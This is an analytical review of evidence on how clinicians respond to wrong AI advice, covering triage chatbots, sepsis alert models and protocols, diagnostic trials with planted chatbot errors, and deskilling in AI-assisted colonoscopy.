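No published experiment seems to have given working triage nurses wrong urgency levels from an AI and compared their decisions with those of nurses working without AI. The closest is described in Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). Dane Morey and colleagues asked 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses to assess ten patients through a remote monitoring display. Participants saw each patient's vital signs and laboratory results, and rated from 0 to 10 how concerned they were that the patient would need emergency care. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's predicted probability of an emergency, its notes on the relevant data, both or neither.

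More accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50 to 60%, but when the AI was most wrong, their performance fell by more than 100%. Performing well meant being more concerned about patients heading for an emergency and less concerned about the others, so a fall that large suggests that participants were more concerned about the wrong patients. The notes did little to prevent this, even when they highlighted data that did not support the prediction. Participants mostly followed the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar.

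This is strong evidence that a conspicuous wrong prediction can mislead nursing students even when they can see data that contradicts it. It is weaker evidence about experienced triage nurses, because only 12 participants were licensed and none of them could see or question a patient.

Wrong AI advice can also mislead qualified staff. Tajima summarises an experiment by Kücking and colleagues in which 223 doctors and nurses judged whether moisture had softened the skin around a wound. Correct AI advice multiplied their odds of a right decision by ten, while wrong advice significantly reduced their accuracy. Participants with more work experience were more accurate.

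Triage also differs from most of these experiments in its time pressure. *Perceptions and attitudes of emergency department nurses toward artificial intelligence applications* puts the time for a triage decision at three to five minutes. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2024) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice improved their performance overall, but wrong advice overturned correct first estimates at a rate of 7%. Time pressure did not make this more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. If the same happened in triage, a hurried nurse would be no more likely to follow a wrong suggestion but might make a larger error when doing so, such as moving a patient from level 2 to level 4 instead of level 3.

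### How often chatbots suggest the wrong level

Researchers have also tested chatbots on triage without involving a nurse or doctor. These tests can measure how often the advice is wrong, but not how often a professional would follow it.

The best-known test examined ChatGPT Health, a consumer service that OpenAI launched in January 2026. In *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) gave it 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. It had to recommend staying at home, seeing a doctor in the next few weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours or going to the emergency department now. It under-triaged 52% of emergencies.

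That figure comes from 64 answers about just two conditions. One was a worsening asthma attack and the other was diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. The researchers tested four more obvious emergencies separately:

| Emergency | Answers that under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack | 28 of 32 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | 5 of 32 |
| Stroke, severe allergic reaction, meningitis and torn aorta | 0 of 128 |

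Across all six conditions, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 17% of the time. Neither 17% nor 52% is a good estimate for emergencies in general, because the result depends heavily on which conditions the researchers chose. The asthma result is still worrying. Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) describes an asthma case in which the chatbot identified early signs of respiratory failure in its explanation but still advised waiting. A nurse might notice the contradiction, but only by reading more than the suggested urgency level.

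OpenEvidence, a service for physicians that retrieves medical literature before answering, did better on the same emergencies. Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence errs on the safe side in a structured test*, found that it under-triaged them in eight of 64 answers (12.5%), all for cases without vital signs or test results. But it recommended unnecessary care for 68% of the patients who could have stayed at home, compared with 64.8% for ChatGPT Health. A nurse who followed such advice would miss few emergencies but might send many people with minor problems to the queue for urgent care.

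The test format also affects the error rate. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six other models one version of each of the four original emergency cases. The models under-triaged 17% of the time when they had to answer in the original format, and 50% when they answered a patient-style message in their own words. All the free-form answers counted as under-triage recommended same-day care, which the scoring treated as "within 24–48 hours".

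Many of the free answers also depended on something the patient had to check or report, such as whether a symptom was getting worse. A triage nurse could often check that at once, so the same answer might be safer for a nurse to use than for a patient. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, so their results can't correct its 52%. That figure comes from tests on 9 to 11 January 2026, and OpenAI may have improved the service since.

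Whether following AI advice helps can depend on the tool. In *Should we leave paediatric emergency triage to artificial intelligence?*, nurses chose the same urgency level as physicians for 53.1% of children, compared with 76.1% for ChatGPT 4o and 47.0% for Grok 3. Nurses who copied every ChatGPT answer would have agreed with physicians more often than they did alone, while copying Grok would have lowered their agreement. Newer models have since replaced both tools.

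### How accurate a triage tool needs to be

Tajima's simulation combines how often the AI is wrong with how often nurses follow it. Its main formula is:

error rate = share of suggestions the nurse follows × share of suggestions that are wrong

The simulation's best-known result is that an AI must be right at least 89% of the time to keep errors below 10% when inexperienced nurses use it for complex tasks. When the AI is right 90% of the time, the model assumes that these nurses follow about 94% of its suggestions, so their error rate is 0.94 × 0.10, or 9.4%. The 89% threshold therefore mostly restates the 10% target, because nurses who follow nearly every suggestion are wrong nearly as often as the AI.

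Tajima estimated the effect of AI accuracy from the online workers who predicted speed-dating outcomes, and set the effects of experience and complexity from theory and earlier research, so the 94% was not measured in nurses. The main formula assumes that nurses are always right when they reject the AI's suggestion. In a version that assumes they are right only 60% of the time on their own, the threshold rises to about 92%.

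Changing the assumption about how many errors nurses catch affects the required accuracy much more. For a target of 20% errors, the required accuracy falls from 78% to 52% if nurses catch about half of the wrong suggestions they would otherwise have followed. Experiments with triage nurses could measure how many they catch. Until someone runs them, the 89% threshold is a poor basis for approving or rejecting a tool.

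A fixed target also doesn't account for how well nurses do without AI. The Swiss nurses rated about 40% of written cases wrongly, so a tool that halved their errors would leave about 20% wrong, well above Tajima's 10% target. The tool could still be worth using, unless nurses rated more emergencies too low with it than without it.

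## Sepsis alerts that nurses are told to follow

A triage nurse who disagrees with a suggested urgency level can assign another one. Sepsis alerts can leave nurses less choice, because hospitals often attach a protocol that sets out what staff must do and how quickly. Hospitals have good reason to want a fast routine, since sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection and early treatment saves lives.

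### Adam Hart's patient

In Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, described one such alert. A few years ago he was helping in the emergency department when an elderly woman arrived by ambulance with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's computer system flagged her for sepsis. The supervising charge nurse told Hart to put her in a room, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required.

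Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that a large dose of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician overheard the argument and ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

This is Hart's version. The hospital would not discuss a specific case, but a spokesperson said it views AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" its staff's judgement. In Euronews' earlier account, *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), the physician ordered a slow infusion of fluids rather than dopamine. The AI Incident Database's entry on the case (2026) lists the alert's developer as unknown.

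The charge nurse relied on the alert and Hart resisted it, but the charge nurse may not have trusted it. A supervisor who doubted the alert might have given the same order because the protocol required it. The alert may also have been right. Low blood pressure can be a sign of sepsis, and neither account mentions whether the woman had sepsis. Hart objected to the treatment, so a more accurate alert would not necessarily have prevented the dispute.

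### How a score becomes an order

A sepsis model estimates a patient's risk from data in the electronic record, such as vital signs and test results. The most widely studied one comes from Epic Systems, which sells electronic record software. The model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100 and recalculates it every 15 minutes. If the score passes a threshold the hospital chose, staff get an alert.

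*Surviving Sepsis Campaign* (Prescott, 2026) describes "code sepsis" protocols, in which an alert from a clinician or an algorithm brings a team to the bedside to assess and treat the patient. Studies of these protocols had mixed results, and the guideline recommends them only conditionally. It makes no recommendation on using AI to screen for sepsis.

Protocols also contain time targets. The Society of Critical Care Medicine's *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026) suggest at least 30 ml of fluid per kilogram of body weight within three hours for patients with septic shock or poor blood flow caused by sepsis. That is 1.8 litres for someone who weighs 60 kg. But the guidelines rate the evidence as low-certainty and tell clinicians to adjust the amount to the individual patient. They also allow up to three hours for investigation before antibiotics when sepsis is only possible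 and the patient is not in shock. A protocol that turns every alert into an immediate order for fluids omits these qualifications.

Hospitals may also have to show how often they meet such targets. The American Hospital Association's *How Adventist Health Glendale Achieved 90% Sepsis Compliance with AI*, a case study by the company Mednition, reports that compliance with SEP-1, a federal measure of sepsis care, rose from 54% to 90% after the hospital introduced a nurse-led protocol and the company's AI. Higher compliance probably means faster treatment for many patients with sepsis, but it doesn't show how often staff gave patients treatment they didn't need.

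The chain of command makes an alert harder to reject. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* describes an alert for a patient of Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. Beebe was sure the alert was wrong because the algorithm had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. Hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol unless a physician approved an override. At Duke University's hospital, nurses had to phone an emergency doctor about every patient the Sepsis Watch system rated as high risk. *AI Can Help Patients—but Only If Doctors Understand It* reports that they ran into trouble with the usual chain of command.

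Under rules like these, a nurse can recognise a wrong alert and still have to act on it. A warning about automation bias would not have helped Hart, because he had already found the evidence against the order. He needed someone with the authority to change it, and a physician happened to be close enough to hear. Euronews reports that the largest American nurses' union wants nurses who disregard automated advice to be protected from discipline.

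### What the first Epic model missed

Hundreds of American hospitals were using Epic's model before outside researchers had properly tested it. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, applied it to the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. They used an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended. Their counts give the following results:

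| Hospital stays | Number | Stays with sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| With an alert | 6,971 | 843 (12%) |
| Without an alert | 31,484 | 1,709 (5%) |
| All | 38,455 | 2,552 (7%) |

The model had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. Seven out of eight patients with an alert did not have sepsis. The absence of an alert lowered the chance of sepsis only from about 7% to 5%, so nurses would have had little reason to feel reassured by it.

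Most of the correct alerts were also for patients doctors were already treating. Only 183 of the 843 patients had not received antibiotics in time. If alerts could have helped only those 183, they could have helped one in 38 of the patients flagged.

Epic replied that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to check many patients, and that a higher one would give doctors and nurses fewer false alarms. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* also quotes the company as saying that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. Both points are fair, but a higher threshold could only have increased the number of missed cases, and the model already missed two in three.

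Part of the dispute was about what counts as sepsis. One of the researchers said in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that its definition of sepsis relied on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. Epic's model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so a score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. That would make the model look accurate without giving the doctor new information.

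A later evaluation found that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. That makes Beebe's doubts about an alert for a leukaemia patient more plausible, although the alert may have come from a different model.

### The second version

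In 2022, Epic released a new version that hospitals can adjust to their own patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original. In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. They set the threshold in each health system so the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases. The area under the curve (AUC) in the table is the chance that a patient with sepsis gets a higher score than one without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

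| Measure | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| AUC, range across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version is clearly better, and its correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis. But even in the health system where its alerts were most often right, 74% of flagged patients did not develop sepsis. Epic also advises against using scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet. Depending on the health system, up to 30% of sepsis cases began within that hour and without a blood count, so the model could not have helped with them.

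The success rate is even lower when staff have to respond to each alert separately. They would have to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. If assessing each alert took ten minutes, that would be 3.5 to almost six hours of work. Many of the alerts would be repeats for the same patient. A hospital can silence repeats, but this does not make the remaining alerts more accurate.

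Tuttle, Maas and colleagues found a similar gap in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). The new version had an AUC of 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score before sepsis began, but 0.62 when they counted every score separately. The second figure is closer to the problem a nurse faces, because a nurse looking at a score doesn't know whether it will be the patient's highest.

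### Alert fatigue and forced compliance

Alert fatigue is the tendency to ignore alerts after too many false ones. Staff who ignore a correct alert are under-relying on the tool, the opposite of what the charge nurse in Nevada was doing. False alarms can contribute to both problems. Staff learn to ignore alerts if they are free to do so, but if they have to follow a protocol that forbids it, each false alarm can lead to an unnecessary intervention.

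Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente's hospital in Modesto, California, told Scientific American that colleagues have trouble trusting alerts from a central monitoring team. He estimates that about half are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to evaluate every alert, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. Kaiser Permanente replied that it rigorously tests and monitors its tools, and that they support clinicians, who make the final decision.

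At UC Davis, Beebe had similar complaints about BioButton, a chest sensor that tracked heart rate, temperature and breathing. It often alerted nurses to a change without indicating what was wrong, and she says she followed up many alarms and found no problem. The hospital stopped using the sensors after about a year, saying they had offered no clear advantage over existing monitoring. Beebe likewise thought nurses were already noticing the sickest patients sooner than the sensors did.

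These accounts show how the alerts can burden nurses, but not how often nurses ignored a correct one. Beebe is a union representative, and her union has campaigned over hospitals' use of AI. Mitchell's estimate that one alert in two is false would be a much lower rate than that of Epic's model, though the two figures may rest on different definitions of a false alert.

Whether staff should be required to follow an alert depends on what it tells them to do. Suppose that 1,000 patients trigger an alert and 200 of them have sepsis. Staff using their own judgement act on 60% of the correct alerts and 20% of the false ones, which is 120 patients with sepsis and 160 without it. Requiring them to act on every alert adds 80 patients with sepsis and 640 without it, or eight unnecessary interventions for each useful one. That may be justified if the required action is a blood test or a doctor's visit,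 but it is much harder to justify if the action is giving two litres of fluid and some of the 640 have failing kidneys.

### Effects on patients

Epic says studies in clinical settings have found better outcomes with its model. Wong, Currey and colleagues did not examine whether the new version reduces deaths, but other researchers have tested sepsis alerts on patients.

The largest randomised trial, SCREEN, covered 60,055 patients in five Saudi hospitals. Its alert used a simple rule based on breathing rate, blood pressure and mental state, not machine learning. The software ran on every ward, but its alerts stayed hidden until the ward's turn came, in random order, to make them visible. The figures below come from Critical Care Reviews:

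| Outcome | Alerts visible | Alerts hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Died in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% |
| Fluids within 12 hours of an alert | 14.4% | 6.8% |
| New dialysis or similar kidney treatment | 4.5% | 3.6% |
| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% |

After statistical adjustment, the risk of death was 15% lower with visible alerts, although the raw rates were almost the same. The adjustment matters because wards switched to visible alerts during the Covid-19 pandemic, and more of the later patients had Covid. The benefit is plausible, but the estimate depends on how well the researchers corrected for these changes.

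The increases in kidney treatment and *C. difficile*, a bowel infection that antibiotics can bring on, remained after adjustment. More aggressive care could have caused them, though the trial can't show that the extra fluids or antibiotics did. Even with a structured response in place, nurses acknowledged alerts for only 73% of flagged patients on wards where the alerts were visible.

A smaller trial in an American emergency department randomised 598 patients with sepsis. For half of them, staff saw a warning in the record and a pharmacist received a notification. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that these patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital instead of 22.5. The trial did not find a difference in deaths. Because its results cover only patients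 who had sepsis, they don't show how false alarms affected patients without it.

Studies without randomisation have often found fewer deaths, but their comparisons are weaker:

- At Johns Hopkins, death rates were 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on alerts from a system called TREWS within three hours, according to *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*. Clinicians may have responded later to patients with more complicated illnesses, who were more likely to die anyway.
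- At UC San Diego, deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after two emergency departments introduced an alert for nurses, HealthDay's *AI Model for Early Prediction of Sepsis Improves Outcomes* (2024) reports. Other aspects of care may have changed at the same time.
- In England's National Health Service, *Digital innovation in healthcare* found a significant fall in deaths at two of three hospital groups that introduced screening tools, after allowing for existing trends.

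An alert can also summon help without prescribing a treatment. Cheng (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality*, describes a study by Nahass and colleagues of a system that automatically notifies a hospital's rapid response team when a patient seems to be deteriorating. The team made more visits and fewer patients died, though the study can't establish that the alerts were the reason. A false alarm leads to an unnecessary visit, but someone examines the patient before deciding whether to give fluids.

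## Doctors given faulty diagnoses by a chatbot

Doctors can ask a chatbot to diagnose almost any patient, whereas sepsis software warns about only one condition. The chatbot's answer usually includes reasons and suggested tests, and no protocol requires the doctor to follow it. Researchers can therefore study how far doctors follow wrong advice when they are free to ignore it.

### The trial in Pakistan

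Ihsan Ayyub Qazi of Lahore University of Management Sciences led a randomised trial, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, with 44 physicians in Pakistan between June and August 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations and ordinary medical references.

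Half of the physicians received ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other half, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. The trial's registration, Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, describes these errors as subtle but clinically significant, and states that trained doctors should be able to identify them. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

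For each case, physicians named three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, the most likely diagnosis and up to three next steps. Three doctors scored the answers without knowing which group each physician was in. Under the registered scoring rules, the most likely diagnosis earned 18 points if it was the best answer and nine if it was reasonable but not the best, while most other items earned one point each. If physicians gave one finding for and one against each diagnosis, the maximum would be 30 points, and a physician who got everything right except the most likely diagnosis would score 12, or 40%.

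*Trust or Verify* (2025), an earlier plan from Lahore University of Management Sciences, gave the leading diagnosis at most two points, the same as one good next step. Under the later rules, adopting a wrong diagnosis affects a doctor's total score much more.

| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% margin) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
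| Accuracy of leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The raw gap in reasoning scores is 11.6 points, smaller than the adjusted gap of 14.0. The adjusted gap is a statistical model's estimate of what the gap would have been if the groups had been alike in the respects the model takes into account. The adjustment implies that, given the same advice, the physicians who received planted errors would have scored about 2.4 points higher than the others. With only 22 physicians in each group, chance can easily produce a lead of that size.

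Both gaps probably understate the effect of a single wrong recommendation. The scores appear to be averages over all six cases, but both groups had the same good advice on three of them. If the groups did equally well on those three, the raw gap on the other three was about 23 points, and it would have been larger among physicians who read the faulty advice.

### What error-free advice leaves out of the comparison

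Both groups had the same model, cases and time limit, so the trial isolates the harm done by the planted errors. It does not measure how useful ChatGPT was, since no group worked without it.

On the assumption above, physicians scored about 85% with good advice and 62% with faulty advice. A physician who would have scored 70% alone therefore gains 15 points from good advice and loses eight from faulty advice, and benefits on average if the tool is right more than about a third of the time. A physician who would have scored 50% alone gains even from faulty advice, which is possible because a recommendation with the wrong diagnosis can still suggest useful tests.

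Some of the lost points may also be unrelated to over-reliance. The physicians with error-free advice were given good answers, whereas some of the others may have missed a diagnosis because they couldn't work it out themselves, not because they followed a wrong one.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) reports on 260 consultations between 13 Spanish family doctors and simulated patients. An AI assistant listened to every consultation, but the doctors saw its suggestions in only some, chosen at random. When its main suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 55.8% of the time if they could see it and 38.8% of the time if they couldn't. Most of these matching errors would therefore have happened anyway, and the 17-point difference was not statistically significant. The assistant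 raised the share of consultations in which the doctor listed the right diagnosis from 62.3% to 74.6%. One of the three researchers works for the company that makes the assistant.

Qazi's team had already compared AI access with no AI in a separate trial, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*. The 58 physicians who completed it had also been trained to use AI. Those with a chatbot scored 71.4%, against 42.6% for those with only conventional resources. Access was a large net benefit in that trial, but the researchers had not planted errors in the chatbot's advice.

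Neither trial included untrained physicians, so neither shows whether the training helped. The planted errors still hurt physicians' performance after 20 hours of training, much as warnings often failed to change how students used ChatGPT's answers. But the errors might have hurt untrained physicians' performance more.

### A traffic light beside the advice

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested a remedy on 72 physicians trained in AI. This time every physician could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of the six cases. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, along with a percentage rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

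The plan in Lahore University of Management Sciences' *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* was to have Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rate their confidence in the recommendation. Their average determined the colour:

- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy on the tests.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
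- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident.

The physicians who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. That is a worthwhile gain from a small change to the screen, though its size is uncertain. Because physicians saw both cues together, it is unclear from the trial whether the light or the accuracy figure was responsible.

The benefit could be much smaller in practice, where a good chatbot is wrong far less than half the time. Suppose the cues raise a physician's score by 15 points when the advice is wrong, but lower it by one point when the advice is right, because they cast doubt on some good recommendations. The average score would then rise by seven points if half of the recommendations were wrong, but fall by 0.2 points if only one in 20 were wrong.

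Planted errors may also be unusually easy for the rating models to detect. If GPT-5.1 had produced a correct recommendation before the researchers altered it, the model had good reason to rate the altered version low. When GPT-5.1 makes its own mistake, it may well repeat that mistake when rating the answer.

### When the rating models share the mistake

Suppose that ChatGPT's accuracy on the tests is 90%. These invented ratings of a wrong recommendation show how the light would respond:

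| Confidence of the three models | Average | Light |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, 20%, 95% | 45% | Red |
| 40%, 95%, 95% | 77% | Red |
| 95%, 95%, 95% | 95% | Orange |
| 100%, 100%, 100% | 100% | Green |

The light turns red if at least one of the three models rates ChatGPT's diagnosis as sufficiently doubtful. The system fails when all three miss an error, because the doctor then sees a reassuring colour beside a wrong diagnosis. If each model misses 30% of ChatGPT's errors, all three will miss about 3% if their misses are independent, but 30% if they miss the same errors.

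Tests outside medicine suggest that models often make the same errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors overlap more between accurate models and between models from the same developer. Using raters from three companies therefore helps, but using GPT-5.1 to rate advice from ChatGPT-5.1 weakens the check.

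A doctor may be a better check on a model's diagnosis than another model. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, cite a comparison on 2,133 written cases in which models' errors resembled one another more than they resembled doctors' errors. They recommend that a hospital test this before buying a tool, by recording doctors' unaided diagnoses and the model's diagnoses on the same cases.

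In one hypothetical example, doctors are wrong in 9.5% of cases and the model in 7.5%. If the errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 0.7% of cases. If the hospital finds that both are wrong in 1.5%, the doctors are a weaker check on the model than their overall accuracy suggests. A slightly less accurate tool could be the better choice if it made its mistakes on different patients than the doctors do.

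Citations can wrongly reassure doctors that an AI's answer is correct. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians working in dermatology answered questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its sources. They judged whether each source supported the AI's answer, and could change their own answers.

| Change after seeing the AI's answer | At least one source seemed to support it | No source seemed to support it |
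|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, adopted right advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Right at first, abandoned after wrong advice | 15 of 23 (65%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

The physicians' overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, even though they sometimes followed bad advice. They were more likely to follow the AI's advice, good or bad, when its sources seemed good to them. This doesn't prove that the sources persuaded them, because physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have judged its sources less critically.

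### Doctors who did worse than the chatbot

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), the best-known trial of chatbot diagnosis, tested 50 American physicians on up to six difficult cases each. All of them could use their usual resources, and half could also use GPT-4. The median score was 76% for doctors with GPT-4, 74% for doctors without it and 92% for GPT-4 alone. The difference between the two groups of doctors could easily be due to chance.

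This looks like under-reliance, but the trial did not record what physicians thought before they consulted GPT-4, so there is no way to tell how often they rejected a right answer. The researchers also refined the prompt they used to test GPT-4 alone, while the physicians wrote their own, so some physicians may never have received answers as good as those that scored 92%.

A later trial with the same cases gives some support to that explanation. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues built a version of GPT-4 that analysed each case, compared its analysis with the physician's and commented on the differences. Physicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's analysis first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. The AI's advice still lowered some scores. Among physicians who answered first, scores for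 the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases after they consulted the AI and fell in 12.

Having the physician answer first also created an unexpected problem, because the AI could see the physician's answers. In a sample of cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI went first. An AI that repeats a doctor's ideas gives the doctor false confirmation. Yet Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes a study in which doctors deferred more to an AI if they saw its recommendation first. A hospital could keep both opinions independent by having the doctor answer first and hiding that answer from the AI.

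### Trials with GPT-5 and in working clinics

Doctors also left much of a stronger model's good advice unused. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) gave 97 participants, mostly kidney specialists, difficult cases with or without suggestions from GPT-5. Participants had the right diagnosis in their top three 57.5% of the time with GPT-5 and 37.2% without it. GPT-5 alone reached 77.1%.

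Participants in the AI group answered before and after seeing GPT-5's suggestions. When they were wrong and GPT-5 was right, they corrected their answer in 85 of 178 cases and failed to do so in the other 52%, which is the measure of under-reliance. Only one of 69 answers that were right at first became wrong after a wrong suggestion. However, the 69 seem to include answers GPT-5 agreed with, because the AI group gave roughly half of the trial's 556 responses and about a quarter of those were right at first, or about 70. Wrong advice must have been given on fewer than 69 of these answers, so over-reliance was probably more common than one in 69.

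The AI group's first answers were right only 25.4% of the time, compared with 37.2% for participants who had no AI. The difference may be chance, or the AI group may have put less effort into a first answer because they knew help was coming. Either way, the AI group's final 20-point lead over the other group is a better estimate of GPT-5's value than its 32-point improvement on its own first answers.

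Written cases give doctors a neat selection of facts that patients rarely provide. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) studied health workers treating real patients at two clinics in Nigeria. The workers drafted a care plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from a language model. Physicians at the clinics saw the same patients and assessed the plans without knowing which ones the AI had influenced.

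The workers changed their prescribing for more than half of the patients, but on average their plans came no closer to the physicians' decisions. They were only slightly more likely to follow a recommendation that matched those decisions than one that did not. The workers were not doctors, and the physicians may sometimes have been wrong. Still, the workers were willing to take the AI's advice but had trouble judging which recommendations to follow.

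## Colonoscopy and the evidence on lost skill

Doctors need skill to tell an AI's good recommendations from its bad ones. If regular use of AI erodes that skill, they will catch fewer of the tool's mistakes and do worse whenever they have to work without it. Except in colonoscopy, most hospitals don't score their doctors' unaided work, so they couldn't detect such a loss.

### A routine score for each doctor

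In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a camera through the large bowel to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. It is a standard measure of colonoscopy quality, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

AI tools for colonoscopy mark suspected growths on the live video. The same doctor's detection rate can differ depending on whether the tool is on. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which such tools raised the rate by 8.1 percentage points. They wanted to know how getting used to the tools affects doctors' detection rate without them.

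### Four Polish centres

In late 2021, four centres in Poland introduced an AI tool made by Olympus. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others, in random order. The researchers compared examinations from the three months before the tool arrived with examinations on AI-free days in the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, while doctors were learning to use the tool. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had an average of 27.6 years' experience.

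| Examinations | Number | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before its introduction | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after its introduction | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI, after its introduction | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6.0 percentage points (margin of error 1.6 to 10.5). The missed adenomas were probably the less dangerous ones, because doctors found as many advanced adenomas per examination as before. They also found eight cancers after AI was introduced, compared with six before. UCSF CODEX's *Editor's Pick* explains that cancers and large growths are easier to see, though 14 cancers are too few to show whether cancer detection changed.

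If the fall is real, some earlier randomised trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, as Budzyń and colleagues suggest, because the doctors in them were also using AI on other patients. A trial that compared only the last two rows of the table would show a gain of 2.9 points with AI, even though doctors had found more adenomas before they had any AI.

### Other explanations for the fall

The days with AI were chosen at random, but patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after its introduction. The comparison that suggests deskilling is between those two periods, so it has the usual weaknesses of a before-and-after study.

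Patients in the later period were slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Adjusting for sex and for being over or under 60 hardly changed the result. But Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the later period, and the centres used the freed capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. These patients may have differed in ways the records don't capture. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of all patients.

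Results from the AI days give some support to this objection. An earlier trial of the same tool found that it raised detection by about 20% in relative terms. If the patients had been similar and the doctors equally careful, detection on AI days should have reached about 34%, but it was only 25.3%. The shortfall could be because doctors had become less careful in their searches or because the patients had fewer adenomas.

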